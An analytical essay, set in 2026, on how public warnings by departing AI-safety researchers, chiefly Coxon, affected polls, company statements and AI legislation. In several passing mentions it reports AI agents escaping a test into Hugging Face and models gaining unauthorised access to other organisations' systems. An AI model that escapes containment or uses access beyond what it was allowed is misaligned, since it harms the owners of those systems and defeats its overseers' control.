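Sources disagree about how many views Sharma's letter received. Lichtenberg reports about 1 million in 48 hours, which would make Coxon's audience well over 100 times as large. But Particle.news' *Anthropic Safeguards Research Lead Resigns With Public Warning* attributes that figure to Forbes, which counted the views on Monday afternoon, the day Sharma left. Notebookcheck's *The world is in peril* puts the total above 10 million. Both counts can be right, because the letter was still spreading when Forbes counted. On the higher figure, Coxon's post had less than 17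 times as many views as Sharma's letter. That gap is still large, but Sharma had already reached more people than Leike, so audiences for such resignations were growing before September.

Seniority does not explain the differences. Hinton is a Nobel laureate, and the signatories of the July letter included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Coxon was 27 and had worked at Anthropic for four months.

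The content of the posts explains more. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but Leike complained about one company's priorities, while Coxon made a simpler and more alarming claim and gave a timeframe. Coxon wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over, and that executives chose milder words for the press.

Coxon's remedy was vaguer. According to *'A gamble with our lives'* (Hajdari, 2026), Coxon said in the thread that recent accidents had made agreements between American laboratories "more viable", and that avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models. He ended by appealing to researchers at the laboratories, not to voters. The July letter made a more definite request and had far more expert support, but it caused much less stir.

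### Why Coxon's post spread

Coxon's warning was hard to dismiss as a sales pitch. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" because he had left two months before his shares in the company would have vested. However, he still owned a stake in OpenAI.

Coxon's colleagues also confirmed what he had said about them. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. These statements are good evidence that people at the company are afraid, but weaker evidence that AI is dangerous, because colleagues who talk every day may share the same mistakes.

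The public had also had a summer of bad news about AI. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, an incident OpenAI called a "warning shot". Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, and a Meta model broke into another company's systems. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. In his view, the Hugging Face breach and results such as OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem had dried the ground.

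Lichtenberg offers a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade" described by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can think of examples. If enough people talk about a danger, it comes to mind more easily and seems more likely, so still more people talk about it. Some also join in because they do not want to look careless or foolish.

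A cascade can start from very little evidence. Suppose each person judges a warning correctly 60% of the time and can see what earlier people said about it. If the first two call it credible, the third should agree even if it seems baseless to them, because two opinions outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position. If the warning is baseless, there is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that the first two people will both endorse it and everyone else will follow, in which case thousands of endorsements would contain no more information than the first two.

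A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he was right. Marks and Benton had worked on AI safety at Anthropic and knew their colleagues' views, so they were adding information as well as repeating Coxon's. They made private worries public, as the organisers of the 2023 joint statement had hoped people would. Most people who shared the post had no such knowledge, so the cascade theory fits them better.

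### What Americans believed

Since April 2023, the polling company YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| Date of survey | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 7 to 11 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 43% |
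| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 45% |

The first survey, YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), was by far the largest, with 20,810 people. Just before this question, YouGov had asked them about a pause in AI development and mentioned "profound risks", which might have frightened them. YouGov therefore repeated the question a few days later, after different opening questions, and got the same result.

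YouGov found that concern had fallen slightly by November 2023, after Hinton's resignation and the joint statement on extinction. It fell further, to 36%, by the end of 2024 (MarketingProfs), then partly recovered (YouGov, 2025) and returned to about its original level (YouGov, 2026). Three years of warnings had produced no lasting increase in concern by the spring of 2026, although it might have fallen further without them.

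A British series seems to show the opposite. When YouGov asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 5% included AI in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% just after the joint statement of May 2023 (YouGov, 2023). But ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, whereas the first American survey came after its release. The two series would be consistent if ChatGPT caused most of the British increase and the statement added little, though they come from different countries and ask different questions.

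By September 2026, opinion had divided politically. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals but was essentially unchanged among conservatives, at 45% and 44%. If about a quarter of adults are liberals, their 19-point rise would by itself add only about five points to the national figure.

The division had begun to appear before Coxon resigned. In a YouGov survey from February and March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some form of technology would end the human race. Later polls show larger gaps. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in late September that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

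This is a problem for anyone who wants lasting limits on AI. A law that only one party supports is harder to pass and easier to repeal, and a treaty needs support from both parties because two thirds of the Senate must approve it.

### Concern without priority

People can say they are concerned in a survey without giving anything up. In YouGov's second survey of April 2023, 25% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race. AI ranked fifth of nine dangers, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. Slightly more people were concerned about AI ending the human race (46%) than about the human race ending from any cause (43%). These answers are inconsistent, but naming a particular cause can make a disaster easier to imagine.

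A better measure is whether people put AI ahead of other problems. *NEW POLL* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Only about 2% did both, so most voters who thought extinction likely did not prioritize AI, and most of the 6% had some other reason to care about it.

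The poll's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far, because someone can worry about extinction and still worry more about the rent. But a politician who ignores these voters' fears of AI risks little at the next election. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes and 45% about AI replacing jobs, compared with 18% about the end of the human race.

Voters' priorities can change quickly. Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the AI poll with Jain, worried that it would take a crisis to make voters care about AI in the same way.

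### How many people wanted to slow down

In the weeks after Coxon resigned, pollsters asked Americans about the pace of AI development in several ways. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects the exact wording of most of the questions. The Politico result comes from *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026).

| Poll in 2026 | What people could agree with | Share agreeing |
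|---|---|---|
| Politico, September | AI is now advanced enough that development should pause outright | 48% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16 to 18 September | Companies should stop (12%) or slow down (43%) research and development | 55% |
| Quinnipiac, 24 to 27 September | Companies should stop (30%) or slow down (47%) "until their safety can be evaluated" | 77% |
| AP-NORC, 24 to 28 September | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
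| Economist/YouGov, 2 to 5 October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |

Opinion is unlikely to have moved 22 points in the week between the CBS News and Quinnipiac polls. Quinnipiac gave people a reason for slowing down and a point at which development could resume, while CBS News gave neither. Many people apparently want companies to check that AI is safe but do not want an indefinite slowdown. The pollsters also used different samples, which may explain some of the gap.

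In April 2023, by contrast, YouGov found that wording made little difference. It randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with arguments for a pause, and 60% with arguments on both sides. All three versions described the same pause, whereas the 2026 polls covered different proposals. The proposal itself may therefore affect support more than the arguments presented with it.

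Questions about the danger vary just as much. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% at least somewhat concerned that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival". YouGov's figure in the spring was 45%, but the questions differ, so the gap doesn't show a 28-point rise in fear. Politico found that about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that AI would destroy humanity, while only 27% in the June survey had called extinction likely.

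Some poll results are more consistent. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents supported making companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. Almost three quarters of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, yet only 26% told Politico that those leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. Critics who call the warnings advertising have therefore not persuaded most of the public.

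Public demand for regulation also predates the autumn of 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in February and March that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. In January, 59% of registered voters told Fox News that the use of AI was moving too quickly. In October, 71% of respondents gave that answer to a similar Economist/YouGov question. Between the two polls, the figure rose from 64% to 82% among Democrats and from 54% to 59% among Republicans, a partisan split much like the one on YouGov's question about extinction.

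### What companies and politicians did

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei called on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing AI development. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea, and Axios later listed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among its supporters. This public agreement among rivals that the race was too fast is a first step towards restraint that none of them would risk alone. But a company gives up very little by endorsing a slowdown until it has to stop doing something its rivals can see.

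President Donald Trump rejected the call. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Hendrix quotes him telling reporters that month that "whoever wins AI, wins". Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, was also dismissive, saying it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". David Sacks used Coxon's warning against Anthropic, arguing that the company should not sell shares to the public until someone had investigated the claims.

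Trump's tone then changed more than his position. The Washington Examiner reported that he announced an AI task force on 4 October. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. But he had already said in September that "we can put guardrails", and on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

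The main federal response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

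| Step in 2026 | Would it bind companies? |
|---|---|
| Amodei's call for a slowdown, 12 September | No |
| White House accord, 29 September | No, the commitments are voluntary |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, unveiled 3 September | Yes, if Congress passed it, with up to 20 years in prison for violators |
| FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill for oversight of advanced models | Yes, if Congress passed it |
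| Bill by Representatives Whitesides and Harrigan | No, it would tell a federal agency to monitor how AI speeds up AI research |

The accord's deadlines concern oversight inside companies and do not limit how fast anyone may develop AI. They are closer to what advocates of anticipatory governance want than to the slowdown Coxon and Amodei asked for. Outside auditors could still matter a great deal if companies let them see the evidence and publish their conclusions. The binding duties on frontier developers in the United States still come from laws that California, New York and Illinois passed before Coxon resigned.

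In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. According to the newsletter Transformer, AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. Voters may therefore have made such laws easier to pass without choosing their representatives because of AI.

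### What else happened in the same months

Opposition to data centres grew quickly in 2026. Lichtenberg reports that polls moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March, about when Sharma resigned. By September, 64% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity prices. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania later moved to pause or restrict construction.

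Opponents of data centres have put more visible physical limits on the AI industry than people who warn of extinction have. Most of these opponents were protecting their electricity bills and neighbourhoods, so their success is not evidence that catastrophe warnings work. Blocking a data centre in one town may also just move it to another, which would make little difference to how fast AI improves.

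Fear for jobs grew as well. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. A June survey, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), found a similar trend. According to TechSpot's *Pew survey*, 71% expected fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% two years earlier. People who already disliked AI because of their bills or their jobs had more reason to listen to researchers who warned that it might kill them.

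### What the warnings can take credit for

Coxon can be credited with the argument that followed his resignation, because the people who joined it mentioned him. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, cited both safety researchers resigning and AI models breaking out of their laboratories, so even in her case the warning was only part of the reason she spoke out.

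Hajdari notes that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence five days before the resignation, so the resignation did not prompt it. News reports nevertheless listed Sanders's plans among the reactions. Earlier warnings may have influenced the two lawmakers.

The effect of Coxon's resignation on Amodei's call is harder to judge. Amodei made the call within days of the resignation and mentioned Coxon by name, so the resignation probably affected when he spoke and how many people listened. But in July, after OpenAI's agents had escaped, more than a thousand employees, including some of Amodei's co-founders, had asked for tools to pace AI development. Amodei might have made the same proposal later in the autumn without the resignation. The accord came 17 days after his call, and the incidents, the coming election and the companies' own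 requests could all have contributed to it.

The published polls cannot show how much the September warnings changed public opinion. The resignation and the Hugging Face breach both happened between YouGov's spring and September 2026 surveys, so the surveys cannot separate their effects. Quinnipiac found that Americans' view of whether AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed between March and late September. Experiments on message effects show that reading about extinction can make it seem more likely, but not how long the effect lasts among millions of people who glimpse a post.

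It may not be possible to divide the credit neatly between warnings and incidents. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a warning alone would raise support for safety laws by 1 point, a serious incident alone by 5, and the two together by 15. The warning then adds 1 point if there has been no incident and 10 if there has. That would explain why similar warnings had so little effect in 2024 and so much in 2026. It would also mean that years of unsuccessful warnings may still have helped, if they prepared people to understand the incident when it came.

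A pollster could distinguish the effect of the next big warning from that of slower developments, such as job fears, by asking the same question every day and looking for an overnight change. With 1,000 respondents before the warning and 1,000 after it, the survey would probably detect a change of about six percentage points. It would not separate the effect of the warning from the effect of reactions by politicians and colleagues, and it would have to continue for months to show whether the change lasted.

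The best-documented path from a warning to a binding rule ran through the California legislature, slowly and without a viral post. The Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a state bill that was vetoed. The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, then returned with the milder SB 53, which is now in force.
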